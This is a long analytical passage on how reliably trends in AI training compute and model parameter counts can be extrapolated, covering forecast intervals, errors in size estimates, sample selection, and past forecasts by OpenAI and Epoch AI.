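In a random walk, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values. Suppose the log sizes in six successive years are 23.0, 23.9, 24.1, 25.2, 25.3 and 26.0. The changes are 0.9, 0.2, 1.1, 0.1 and 0.7, which add up to 3.0 and average 0.6. The total equals the last value minus the first, 26.0 minus 23.0, because each value in the middle is added once and subtracted once. Changing the third value would change the estimated shock, and so the width of the interval, but not the central forecast.

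Collecting more data from the same period therefore does little to improve the forecast. Quarterly values for those five years would not change the first and last values, so the estimated drift would stay the same. Only a longer history makes the drift more certain. The extra values do improve the estimate of the shock. With twenty quarterly changes, the multiplier falls from 2.78 to 2.09 and the one-year half-width from 3.0 yearly shocks to 2.3.

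An error in the latest value affects both the starting level of the forecast and its drift. If the estimate for the newest model is too high by a factor of two, a forecast based on five yearly changes will be too high by a factor of 2.3 after one year and 2.6 after two. A line fitted to all the points is less sensitive to such an error, which is an advantage when the newest estimate is poor.

### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

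Farmer and Lafond tested whether real errors follow their formula, using yearly unit costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, hard drives, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals. Most of the cost data came from a database at the Santa Fe Institute.

They made hindcasts, which are forecasts made as if the later data did not yet exist. For each technology they took six consecutive years of costs, estimated the drift and the shock, and forecast every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. Then they moved the window forward a year and repeated this, making 6,391 forecasts in all. Costs of chemicals move far less from year to year than costs of computer memory, so they divided each miss by the estimated shock for that technology and window. This let them pool all the misses and compare them with the formula.

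The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but squared errors were roughly twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelation, a relationship between shocks in successive years. In their extended model, each yearly change contains a new shock plus a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, so a bad year tends to be followed by another and errors accumulate faster. A θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors across the 20 horizons. Estimating θ separately for each technology and averaging gave only about 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low.

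They also derived a formula for this extended model, but it is a poor approximation when m is as small as five, so they used simulations for the comparison. They generated artificial cost histories with the same lengths, growth rates and volatility as the real ones, ran the same forecasting procedure, and repeated this many times to see how large the errors should be.

Even with θ at 0.63, the real errors at one and two years were larger than the simulated average. Chance could explain the difference, though only just at one year. So the model fitted least well at the short horizons that matter here, and it understated the errors there. A rough correction is to double the variance, which raises the one-year half-width for m = 5 from 3.0 to 4.3 yearly shocks. With a shock of 0.3 OOM, the half-width grows from a factor of 8 to about 20 at one year, and from 25 to more than 90 at two.

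Forecast errors fell as Farmer and Lafond raised m, the number of past changes used to estimate the trend, from 4 to 16. The drop was roughly what we would expect if each technology's growth rate stays the same. If growth rates changed often, old data would mislead and a short window could do better. Many trend lines for AI models use histories of three changes or fewer. Farmer and Lafond could not test windows that short, because at m = 3 the t distribution has infinite variance and the average squared error does not converge.

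The test's 6,391 forecasts overlap heavily, so they contain far less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, which is another reason for the simulations. Farmer and Lafond also selected the technologies with hindsight. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, including nuclear electricity, whose costs had risen. Someone forecasting from the first six years of data could not have known which ones to drop.

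The closest thing to a replication is *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, in which an overlapping team, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), forecast costs from cumulative production instead of from time alone. They used 51 of the same technologies, so the results aren't independent evidence. The errors were again compatible with a random walk with autocorrelated shocks, but the autocorrelation was hard to estimate. An average across technologies gave 0.19, while matching the forecast errors suggested about 0.4. The matched value also changed with the length of the window and the longest horizon, which they took as a sign that the model was wrong in some respect or that the process was changing over time. They also warned that their data came from examples in the literature and probably had a strong sample bias. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025)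 brings together a decade of the group's work, which again concerns performance curves for technologies.

### Do results on costs apply to model sizes?

Model sizes grow much faster than most of these costs fell. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster trends also had larger shocks, and fitted two simple curves to this relationship. For fivefold yearly growth, the straight-line fit implies a yearly shock of 0.54 OOM and the other implies 0.31. Both estimates are extrapolated well beyond the data, since the fastest technology in the sample was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year, with a shock of 0.36 OOM. But they suggest that 0.3 is at the low end for AI. With a shock of 0.54, the one-year forecast interval from six yearly points extends a factor of 44 in either direction, even before any correction for autocorrelation.

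Model size is also a quantity, and Farmer and Lafond expected quantities to be harder to extrapolate than costs. In their exploratory work, production seemed more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. Wind power had a dramatic break in its growth around 1988, and a forecast of nuclear power from production data in 1980 would have been far more optimistic than one made when they were writing. Wagenvoort's thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), models the spread of energy technologies with curves that level off. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes similar curves alongside the random walk. An S-curve looks almost exponential in its early years, so choosing it over an exponential makes little difference to a one-year forecast until growth starts to slow.

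Another objection is that a few firms choose the size of the largest models, whereas the price of a chemical depends on many buyers and producers, and nobody decides what it will be next year. A training run has a budget, a schedule and a data centre that somebody ordered years earlier. Lafond and colleagues argue similarly that when people can decide how much to produce, a forecast that depends on that decision is more useful than one based on time alone. For AI, that would mean forecasting the largest model for a given level of spending or set of data centres, and forecasting the spending or data centres separately.

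It isn't clear whether having only a few firms train frontier models makes their size more or less predictable. Construction plans contain information about the next year that a random walk doesn't use, which should reduce the error. But a single cancelled run can move the whole series because there are too few other firms to average it out.

The autocorrelation in the cost data may not apply to AI models either. Many of the cost figures are averages over a year, and Farmer and Lafond note that such averaging can create autocorrelation in a series that had none. Training compute is recorded for each model rather than averaged over a year, so this cause is absent. Firms that reuse data centres and copy each other's plans may produce autocorrelation of their own, but its size can't be estimated from the cost data. The value of 0.63 is therefore a reason to widen the interval for AI models,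 but it can't be used to calculate by how much.

### Why the largest model is a special case

A technology has a unit cost every year, but a year can pass without a new largest model. Poleg's monthly chart shows the largest estimate for any model published so far, so it stays flat until a larger model appears and can fall only if somebody revises an old estimate.

By Epoch's estimates, the record was 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of both 2023 and 2024, set by Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Grok 4 had raised it to 5 × 10²⁶ by the end of 2025, and it was the same in December 2026. The yearly growth factors are therefore 1, 10 and 1, and the estimated drift is 2.2-fold a year. Reading the same record every July from 2023 to 2026 gives factors of 2.4, 10 and 1 and a drift of 2.9-fold a year. Two forecasters could use the same models and formula and still disagree about the trend, only because they chose different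 months.

The random-walk formula handles such a series badly. From the December readings, it forecasts 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the end of 2027, with a 95% interval extending a factor of about 740 either way. The lower end, 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is less than a hundredth of the existing record, and a record can't shrink. Also, if size grew by an average of 0.6 OOM a year with normally distributed shocks (standard deviation 0.3 OOM), a year would have about a 2% chance of no growth, yet two of the last three years had none.

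Long gaps between records are common in random series, even when the process behind them stays the same. *Record statistics and persistence for a random walk with a drift* (Majumdar, Schehr and Wergen, 2012) reviews the mathematics. For independent draws from a fixed distribution, the chance that the tenth value after the first sets a new record is 1 in 11. For a random walk without drift, it is about 18%, and the longest-standing record lasts on average for 63% of the walk. With upward drift and ordinary shocks, new records arrive at a steady average rate. Record-setting releases can still be far apart, as when AlphaGo Zero's compute record stood for years.

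Suppose, for example, that a new largest model appears exactly every 18 months, and each is 11 times as large as the last. Average growth is then fivefold a year, as in Epoch's trend. The forecaster knows the average growth but not where in the cycle the industry is.

| Horizon | Forecast from the smooth trend | What happens to the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1× | unchanged (94%) or 11× (6%) |
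| 6 months | 2.2× | unchanged (67%) or 11× (33%) |
| 1 year | 5× | unchanged (33%) or 11× (67%) |
| 2 years | 25× | 11× (67%) or 121× (33%) |

Shortening the horizon makes a miss less likely, but the miss can still be large. Although the trend in this example never changes and the forecaster knows it perfectly, the one-year forecast is always wrong. It is five times too high if no release falls inside the year, and too low by a factor of 2.2 if one does. The one-month forecast is nearly always close, but one time in eighteen it is too low by a factor of ten.

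Irregular releases make the problem worse. If new records arrive at random, once every 18 months on average, the chance of a year without one rises from 33% to 51%, and the chance of two or more in a year is 14%. A gap of at least 17 months, like the one since Grok 4, would happen 39% of the time even if the trend had not changed. Such a gap is therefore weak evidence that growth has slowed, and the companies' secrecy weakens it further.

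The two versions of the example also lead to different forecasts for the next month. On the fixed schedule, 17 months without a record means the next one is due within a month. With random arrivals, the wait so far makes no difference, and the chance of a new record in the next month is still about 5%. A forecaster can't tell from the sizes of past models which version is closer to the truth, but might be able to tell from news of a company's training run.

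How much timing matters depends on how the forecast is used. A data-centre planner may not care whether a model arrives in December or March, but the difference can change the answer for a regulator who needs to know whether any model will exceed a threshold on 1 January.

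## How much depends on which models are counted and how well their sizes are known?

Most of the past model sizes used to fit a regression line or a random walk are estimates, and for the newest models they are often outsiders' guesses, but both methods treat them as known. The forecast also depends on which models are included. From a single database, Epoch AI obtained growth rates that compound to between elevenfold and ninetyfold over two years, depending on that choice.

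### Working out compute from a published paper

Outsiders can estimate training compute fairly well when a developer describes the model in detail. Amodei and Hernandez used two methods for the trend they published at OpenAI in 2018. If a paper described the network fully, they counted the additions and multiplications needed for one training example and multiplied that count by the number of examples processed. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation (the share of peak speed a chip reaches in practice), which was usually 33% for graphics processors.

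AlexNet's training compute can be calculated from its hardware and training time or by counting operations. It was trained for about five and a half days on two processors, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion operations a second, which at 33% utilisation gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting operations gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI published both estimates for four other systems, and the two estimates for each system differ by 11% to 47%.

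Those cases are well documented. Overall, Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be right within a factor of two to three, and their estimate for Google's 2016 translation system shows why. The chips and training time they could find were for a run on a much smaller dataset. The production model used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but passed over it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. They took the geometric mean of that range, about 32, which could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

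Sevilla and colleagues used the same methods. To allow for errors, they multiplied each model's estimate by a separate random number between ½ and 2, refitted the trend, and repeated this a thousand times. Their intervals therefore cover independent errors, but not errors shared by many models, which would arise if a common assumption, such as 33% utilisation, were wrong.

A factor of two in a compute estimate can decide whether a model counts as a record. Alex Lyzhov calculated in 2021 that GPT-3 had taken 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system from October 2017. In the dataset that Sevilla and colleagues compiled, GPT-3 came in slightly below AlphaGo Zero, which kept its record until August 2021. Forecasters using different estimates could therefore disagree about whether the record rose in 2020.

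### Inferring the size of a secret model

Around 2023, the leading developers largely stopped publishing the sizes of their models. Thompson (2026), who maintains a public table of model sizes, estimates the missing ones from prices, benchmark scores, the chips a company owns, open models of similar ability, rumours and private conversations with staff. When his table gives 2 trillion parameters for a closed model, he means between 1 and 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion on a more cautious reading.

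Price and speed are informative because a model with more active parameters does more arithmetic and fetches more data from memory for each token, so it costs more to run and usually responds more slowly. But price also depends on the company's profit margin, and both price and speed depend on which chips the company uses, how many bits it uses to store each parameter, and how many customers' requests it processes together.

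Even a perfect estimate of a model's active parameters would leave the total number uncertain. Among the open models that Thompson lists, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about six times as many total parameters as active ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 33 times as many. An outsider who inferred 50 billion active parameters from a price could reasonably put the total anywhere from 300 billion to 1.6 trillion.

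Thompson's best evidence for his approach comes from xAI. He had estimated that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had about 3 trillion parameters each, and on 15 November 2025 Elon Musk, who runs the company, said that both were based on a 3-trillion-parameter model. This support is weaker than it looks, because the match is only one success if the two models share a base, and Thompson picked it as his clearest example. Musk's figure is also a round number from a public remark, not a documented count.

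For other models, estimates made by different methods can differ widely. Thompson puts o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at about 200 billion parameters and quotes a matching figure from Erdil, who warned that his figure could easily be off by a factor of two. An estimate based on a test of o1's factual knowledge was 3.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 10.3 trillion. Even the top of Erdil's range, 400 billion, is a third of the bottom of that interval.

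### GPT-5.5: 9.7 trillion parameters or 1.5 trillion?

The knowledge test comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026). It is based on the idea that a model can solve a puzzle by reasoning, but must have stored a fact like the year an obscure college was founded. Experiments that Li cites suggest a network can store only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts should have more parameters.

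Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Many of the hardest ask about little-known computer scientists. To set the tiers, he used six models of increasing capability, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and placed each question according to which of them could answer it. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one cost a point, while a refusal scored zero. He averaged the points within each tier and then across tiers. For 89 open-weight models, with known sizes from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, he fitted this line:

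A = 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀ N

Here A is the average score and N is the number of parameters in billions. A tenfold increase in parameters adds 14.7 percentage points to the score. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li put its score into the equation and solved for N. GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%, which gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

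Estimating a model's size from its score magnifies small differences in score. A difference of five percentage points, which might come from a model's tendency to refuse uncertain questions, changes the estimated size by a factor of 2.2. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is also an extrapolation, since it is six times the size of the largest model used to fit the line. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.6, and 88% of predictions were within a factor of three. The worst prediction was 490 billion parameters for a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia.

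Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found that 131 of the questions, or 9%, were ambiguous or had wrong answers. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have Cape Simpsons. A quarter of the questions about researchers used names shared by more than one established scientist.

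They also found that Li's code raised every negative tier average to zero, although his paper stated that these averages could fall below zero. This helped small models, which tend to guess wrongly at hard questions instead of refusing. Without this floor, the average score of models under 1 billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while that of models above 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. The same range of sizes now covered a much wider range of scores, so a difference of ten percentage points corresponded to a factor of 2.3 in size instead of 4.8. The estimates for the highest-scoring closed models therefore fell the most.

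The table shows some results before and after both corrections, in trillions of parameters, with 90% prediction intervals. The last three models are open, so their true sizes are known.

| Model | True size | Li's original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | secret | 9.7 (3.2–29) | 1.5 (0.26–8.3) |
| GPT-5 | secret | 4.1 (1.4–12) | 1.3 (0.23–7.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | secret | 4.0 (1.3–12) | 1.1 (0.20–6.5) |
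| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 | 3.1 (1.0–9.4) | 0.68 (0.12–3.9) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.59 (0.20–1.8) | 0.56 (0.10–3.2) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.42 (0.14–1.3) | 0.76 (0.13–4.3) |

For GPT-5.5, the two intervals overlap, but each central estimate lies outside the other estimate's interval. The correction also widened the interval from a factor of 3 in either direction to a factor of 5.7.

The corrected estimate doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters. One commenter objected that any scoring formula is arbitrary and that removing the floor makes the line fit worse. The fit does get worse, with R² falling from 0.92 to about 0.8. However, the corrected estimates are closer to the true sizes of Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and only slightly further off for DeepSeek-V3. Three models are too few to show which version is more accurate, and Li used Kimi K2.5 to help set the tiers. Benjamin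 and Lawrence didn't claim to have found the right number. They took the gap between the original and corrected estimates as a sign that the method is unreliable for closed models, though they found that factual recall was still linked to size among open ones.

Li largely agreed in his reply to the reanalysis. He wrote that he had produced the paper with AI agents in about four days, without any review. He conceded that "no single point estimate is honest" and listed results for ten combinations of scoring rule and calibration set, with estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters.

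Li originally chose the scoring rule that gave the highest R² among open models, but in his list the best-fitting rule depends on which models are counted. With all 89 models, the rules with a floor fit better and give more than 8 trillion parameters. With only the 37 mixture-of-experts models, the rules without a floor fit better and give 2.6 or 4.2 trillion. He has since revised the paper to drop the penalty for wrong answers, and its abstract now calls the instrument "deliberately coarse". The stated interval is still a factor of three either way, which covers the scatter of models around one fitted line but not the choice among lines.

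The dispute greatly affects trends in parameter counts. Suppose a forecaster draws a trend from GPT-4, using Erdil's figure of 1.8 trillion parameters, to GPT-5.5, about three years later. With Li's original estimate for GPT-5.5, parameter counts grew 1.7-fold a year and would reach 29 trillion after another two years. With the corrected estimate, they shrank by 7% a year and would fall to 1.3 trillion over the same two years.

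### How an error passes through a fitted line

Such errors may cancel out when a line has several points, depending on how the errors are related to one another and which points they affect.

A least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of the log sizes of past models. In the notation of the prediction-interval formula, a model released at date xᵢ has this weight in a forecast for date x₀:

wᵢ = 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)/Sxx

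With five models a year apart, the weights are as follows.

| Forecast | Oldest | Second | Third | Fourth | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year past the last point | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Two years past the last point | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The oldest models have negative weights because overestimating their sizes flattens the line and lowers the forecast. Overestimating the newest model's size raises both the line's level and its slope. If that estimate is too high by a factor of 2, the one-year forecast is too high by a factor of 1.7 and the two-year forecast by a factor of 2. A random-walk forecast is even more sensitive to an error in the newest estimate.

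Independent errors in the size estimates partly cancel, but less so when there are few points. If each estimate is independently off, typically by a factor of two, the resulting error in a one-year forecast is also typically a factor of two with five yearly points, 1.6 with ten, and about 1.3 with 42 models spread evenly over five and a half years. Independent errors also add scatter around the trend line, so the ordinary prediction interval already allows for them.

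An error shared by all the size estimates does not add scatter around the trend, so it is hard to detect from the data. If every estimate is twice the true value, the growth rate is still correct, but every forecast is too high by a factor of two. This may not matter if people measure future models in the same way, but it matters to a regulator comparing the forecast with a legal threshold.

A shared error that changes over time affects the slope as well. Suppose the published estimates leave out reinforcement learning, which was negligible for the oldest of the five models but made up half of the newest one's training compute. If the share of compute included in the estimates fell steadily from all of it to half, the one-year forecast would be too low by a factor of 2.4, and the points would still lie on a straight line.

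Changing the method partway through can be just as harmful. Suppose a forecaster takes three older sizes from papers and infers the newest two by a method that overestimates them by a factor of two. Those two estimates have a combined weight of 1.3 in the one-year forecast, which is then too high by a factor of 2.5, more than the error in either estimate. Anyone whose series crosses 2023 is in roughly this position, because outsiders know least about the newest sizes, which have the most weight.

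### Which models go on the chart

Even with perfect measurements, the estimated growth rate would depend on which models the forecaster included. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI tried many such choices on one database. In the table below, "notable" models have a highly cited paper, a record result on a recognised benchmark, historical importance or significant use. "Top ten" models ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. All the periods end in May 2024.

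| Models counted | Starting from | Growth per year | Interval | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 | 28× |
| Large-scale models, older definition | 2010 | 3.7× | 3.4–4.0 | 14× |
| Top ten, without the AlphaGo outliers | about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 | 18× |
| Top ten, with the AlphaGo outliers | about 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1 | 11× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 | 90× |
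| Top ten language models | mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 | 25× |
| Meta's largest models | July 2015 | 7.1× | 4.8–10.1 | 50× |
| All notable models | February 2022 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8 | 19× |

Most of the intervals are 90% confidence intervals for the growth rate. Epoch describes the intervals for Meta and for the top ten language models as 90% in one place and 80% in another.

Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the slowest rate in the table gives 5.4 × 10²⁷ two years later and the fastest gives 4.5 × 10²⁸. This comparison is a little unfair, because the fastest rate is for all notable language models, and few people would apply it to the frontier. Early language models were small and grew quickly while catching up with the largest systems in other fields. Epoch found that the training compute of the top ten language models grew more slowly after about mid-2020, once they had caught up. Without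 the rows for all notable language models and for Meta, the central rates still give between 11-fold and 28-fold growth over two years.

The estimate in the last row uses only recent data, and its interval is wide. Over two years, the low end compounds to 2.3-fold growth and the high end to 139-fold growth.

The first two rows cover the same years and the same database, and differ only in the definition of a frontier model. Under the older definition, from Sevilla and colleagues, a model counted as large-scale if its compute was far enough above the average for models released around the same time. Sevilla and colleagues had picked out these models by eye and then chosen a cutoff that reproduced their selection. They disclosed this and cautioned that other readings of the data were possible. Replacing that rule with a simple top ten doubled the implied growth over two years.

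The two AlphaGo rows differ because of only two models. AlphaGo Master appeared in January 2017 with 22 times as much training compute as any earlier model in the data used by Sevilla and colleagues, and AlphaGo Zero roughly doubled that in October. Because these two points are so high, they steepen a trend line that ends in 2017 and flatten one that begins around then.

Epoch preferred to leave out the AlphaGo systems because they were game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games to generate their own training data. That distinction is reasonable for studying language models of that period, but a forecaster at the end of 2017 would have had little reason to discard the two largest training runs in the world. The distinction is also less clear now that developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, the technique behind AlphaGo.

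The growth estimate also depends on the form of the trend. The 3.3-fold and 4.2-fold rates come from a line that bends around 2018. If the line can instead break and restart at a different level, estimated recent growth rises to 4.4-fold with the AlphaGo models and 4.8-fold without them. A break lets the line drop after the high points of 2017, whereas a bent line has to flatten to connect them to the later points. Epoch said that its conclusion of about fourfold growth at the recent frontier was sensitive to these choices and that it was not confident in the interpretation.

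### Seven models on a nearly perfect line

The most striking change in a published trend comes from Sevilla and colleagues, who split the large-scale models at the release of AlphaZero in December 2017 and gave 95% intervals for the doubling times.

| Models | Period | Number | Doubling time | R² | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale | September 2015 – December 2017 | 7 | 3.0 months (2.1–3.5) | 0.95 | 256× |
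| Large-scale | December 2017 – February 2022 | 15 | 8.7 months (5.4–14.6) | 0.68 | 6.8× |
| Regular-scale | September 2012 – December 2017 | 24 | 4.5 months (3.2–7.8) | 0.48 | 40× |
| Regular-scale | December 2017 – February 2022 | 47 | 4.2 months (3.1–6.0) | 0.46 | 52× |

The seven early models were a forecaster's dream. They lay close to a straight line, and even the slow end of the interval implied a doubling every three and a half months. Yet the later large models doubled only every 8.7 months, and the two intervals don't come near each other. Over two years, the early rate predicts 38 times as much growth as the later one. (Amodei and Hernandez based their 3.4-month doubling time on data from much the same years.)

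The opposite happened among regular-scale models. Their trend had an R² below 0.5 in both periods, but its doubling time barely changed. Judging the trends in 2017 by how well they fitted the data would therefore have favoured the less stable one.

R² describes only the models inside the period, so it can't show whether companies will keep scaling at the same rate. Steep growth also tends to produce a high R², as it did with GPT-1 to GPT-3. Assuming evenly spread release dates, the seven early models scattered around their trend line by about 0.18 OOM and the fifteen later ones around theirs by about 0.35 OOM. Even with the later models' scatter, the early trend would have had an R² of about 0.84.

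Several of the seven models were also successive versions of DeepMind's Go-playing system, so the models were not independent evidence, and the line partly traced how one company expanded one project. Such versions can fit a trend very well while the project lasts, but the next record had to come from another project. Lyzhov's comparison shows that GPT-3, which came more than two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero, used at most about one and a half times as much compute.

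Sevilla and colleagues thought the apparent slowdown in large models could be noise, but that would not make the early trend a reliable basis for forecasting. If chance can produce a difference this large between two periods, a line through seven models provides little information about the next two years, however straight it looks.

### Does a fixed selection rule solve the problem?

Analysts can avoid picking points by eye if they use a rule such as "the ten largest models at release", and they can test whether the exact number matters. Epoch AI repeated its fit with every number from the five largest models to the twenty largest. The growth rate stayed between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year, a difference of only 12% after two years. Epoch also noted that its recent samples of notable models, frontier models and language models all gave central estimates of roughly four- to fivefold growth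 a year.

This is a better way to estimate an average growth rate than fitting a line through three or seven hand-picked models. But the agreement between the trends is weaker evidence than it seems, because the samples overlap. GPT-4, for instance, counts as a notable model, a frontier model and a large language model, and it is also part of OpenAI's own trend. If Epoch's estimate for it is wrong, it biases all four trends in the same direction.

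The test also varied only the number of models. Every version covered 2010 to 2024 and included the AlphaGo systems, and those choices mattered much more than the number of models. In the same test, Epoch compared a single straight line with a line that has a break, and the line with a break did better in every resampled dataset for every number of models tried. The estimate of about 5.3-fold is therefore stable, but it is an average over a period in which growth changed. Epoch advised using four- to fivefold for recent years.

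Epoch reported results only for five or more models, while many forecasts concern the single largest. Sevilla and colleagues advised against fitting trends to record-setting models because outliers are likely to dominate them. They had seven record-setters for 2016 to 2022, and the 95% interval for growth ran from 0.3 to 1.6 orders of magnitude a year. Leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero lowered the top of that interval to 0.6, which cut the highest plausible growth over two years from about 1,600-fold to 16-fold. It also raised the number of record-setters to nine, because models that the two Go systems had outranked now counted as records.

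## How have extrapolations of training compute turned out?

Some extrapolations of training compute have been very accurate, and others have been wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. OpenAI's 2018 trend overshot within two years. In 2024, Epoch AI recommended assuming growth of four to five times a year, which came close to the training compute of both record-setting models that followed. But the largest published estimate hasn't grown since July 2025, so forecasts for 2026 look far too high, although outsiders can't tell whether a larger model exists.

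### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

In May 2018, Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI published a trend in training compute that ran from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Compute grew about 300,000-fold over those five years, doubling every 3.4 months. They gave several reasons why the growth might continue. Startups were designing chips specifically for AI. The largest training runs used hardware that had cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Companies used most of their chips to run finished models and could switch some chips to training.

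Amodei and Hernandez argued mainly that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". They thought growth in training compute could continue for several more years with enough economic incentive. They also wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, and that cost and physics would eventually limit it. Extending their line tests the trend, but it would be unfair to call the result their forecast, because they did not predict the size of any future model.

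GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. At one doubling every 3.4 months, training compute should have grown about 590-fold. By Alex Lyzhov's estimate it grew only 1.5-fold, so a forecast starting from AlphaGo Zero was about 390 times too high.

Lyzhov made his comparison in 2021, almost three years after OpenAI's post, and knew of no training run larger than GPT-3's. He counted less than one doubling of training compute between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years. A model on OpenAI's trend line would have needed roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, and he thought training it would cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. If the trend line starts from AlphaGo Zero instead, the gap is about 3,100 times.

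These two figures differ so much because AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend line. OpenAI showed its calculations for eleven other systems, and a least-squares line through those and AlphaGo Zero has a doubling time of 3.3 months, close to the published 3.4. AlphaGo Zero used more than ten times as much compute as this line gives for its date. Extending the line from its value on that date at the published rate gives about 25 times GPT-3's compute in May 2020 and about 200 times in April 2021. The April 2021 figure is within a factor of two of Lyzhov's rough figure.

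Starting from the latest value, as a random-walk forecast does, made the error more than ten times larger here, because that value was an outlier that later models did not build on.

OpenAI did not publish a prediction interval. For the reconstructed line, the regression formula gives a 95% interval for May 2020 that extends a factor of about 2,600 either way. GPT-3 missed the line by a factor of 25, which is well inside that interval and so quite compatible with the data, but the doubling time alone would not have shown this. The interval is so wide because the twelve systems scatter around the line by 1.1 orders of magnitude. Much of the scatter comes from DQN, a small game-playing network, but without DQN the interval still extends a factor of about 200 either way.

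Why growth slowed is uncertain. Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that early experiments used little of the computing power already available, so researchers could scale up quickly once they saw that larger models worked better. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to build. Epoch was not confident in this explanation. If it is right, the 3.4-month doubling could last only until training runs caught up with the available computing power.

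Lyzhov's cost estimate is consistent with OpenAI's point that spending had room to grow, since even $1.5 billion was a tiny part of a trillion-dollar hardware budget. But no company chose to spend $1.5 billion on a single model.

### Did AlphaGo Zero really hold the record?

The size of this miss depends on how much compute AlphaGo Zero used, and estimates of that have changed greatly. AlphaGo Zero held the record for 31 months according to Lyzhov's figures, and for almost four years according to Sevilla and colleagues' figures.

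In November 2026, Epoch AI's table listed AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/200 of the figure implied by OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth. On that estimate, AlphaGo Zero never held the record for training compute, because Google's 2016 translation system had already used ten times as much, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The new figure for AlphaGo Zero may leave out its simulated games, which took most of the compute.

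OpenAI's growth rate is too high on the revised figures too. From the translation system to GPT-3, record training compute grew 47-fold in 44 months, or 2.9-fold a year. Doubling every 3.4 months would have produced growth of about 8,000-fold, roughly 170 times the actual increase.

### Epoch AI's projection for 2025

In 2022, Epoch AI simulated 10,000 possible paths for the compute of the largest training run. Each path began that year and grew at a rate estimated from a random resample of past models, with a central doubling time of about six months. Each also included a date by which growth would slow towards the pace of Moore's law, doubling about every 20 months. Epoch took these dates from three scenarios based on a cost argument that Ryan Carey made in 2018. The slowdown was about 8, 12 or 18 years away in these scenarios, and Epoch gave most of the weight to the 8-year one.

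The slowdown had little effect on the projection for 2025, which was close to a simple extension of the trend. The simulation moved gradually from the fast growth rate to the slow one, and even with a slowdown eight years away, the fast rate still had a weight of about 93% after three years.

The median projection for 2025 was 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Three models released that year exceeded the range. Epoch's table lists Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10²⁶, GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ and Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4's training compute was more than six times the median and 3.6 times the upper limit.

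Epoch gave the year but no date within it, and the forecast's accuracy depends heavily on the date chosen. On 1 January 2025 the largest model was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which was well inside the forecast range, and the median was too high by a factor of 1.6. On 17 February, Grok 3 set a new record above the range.

The range was also too narrow for a single largest model. Every simulated path was a smooth curve, so the spread came only from uncertainty about the growth rate and the date of the slowdown. Real records rise in jumps. Grok 3, for example, used seven times as much compute as the previous record-holder, while the top of the range was only 1.7 times the median. Simulating only smooth curves is much the same mistake as using the confidence interval of a slope to bound the compute of the next model.

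Epoch called its results "projections, not predictions" and said they showed what past trends would imply if naively extended. It did not expect them to be particularly good predictions because it thought Moore's law might break down in the coming decades, which would make the projections too high. The projection for 2025 was instead too low.

### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra in hindsight

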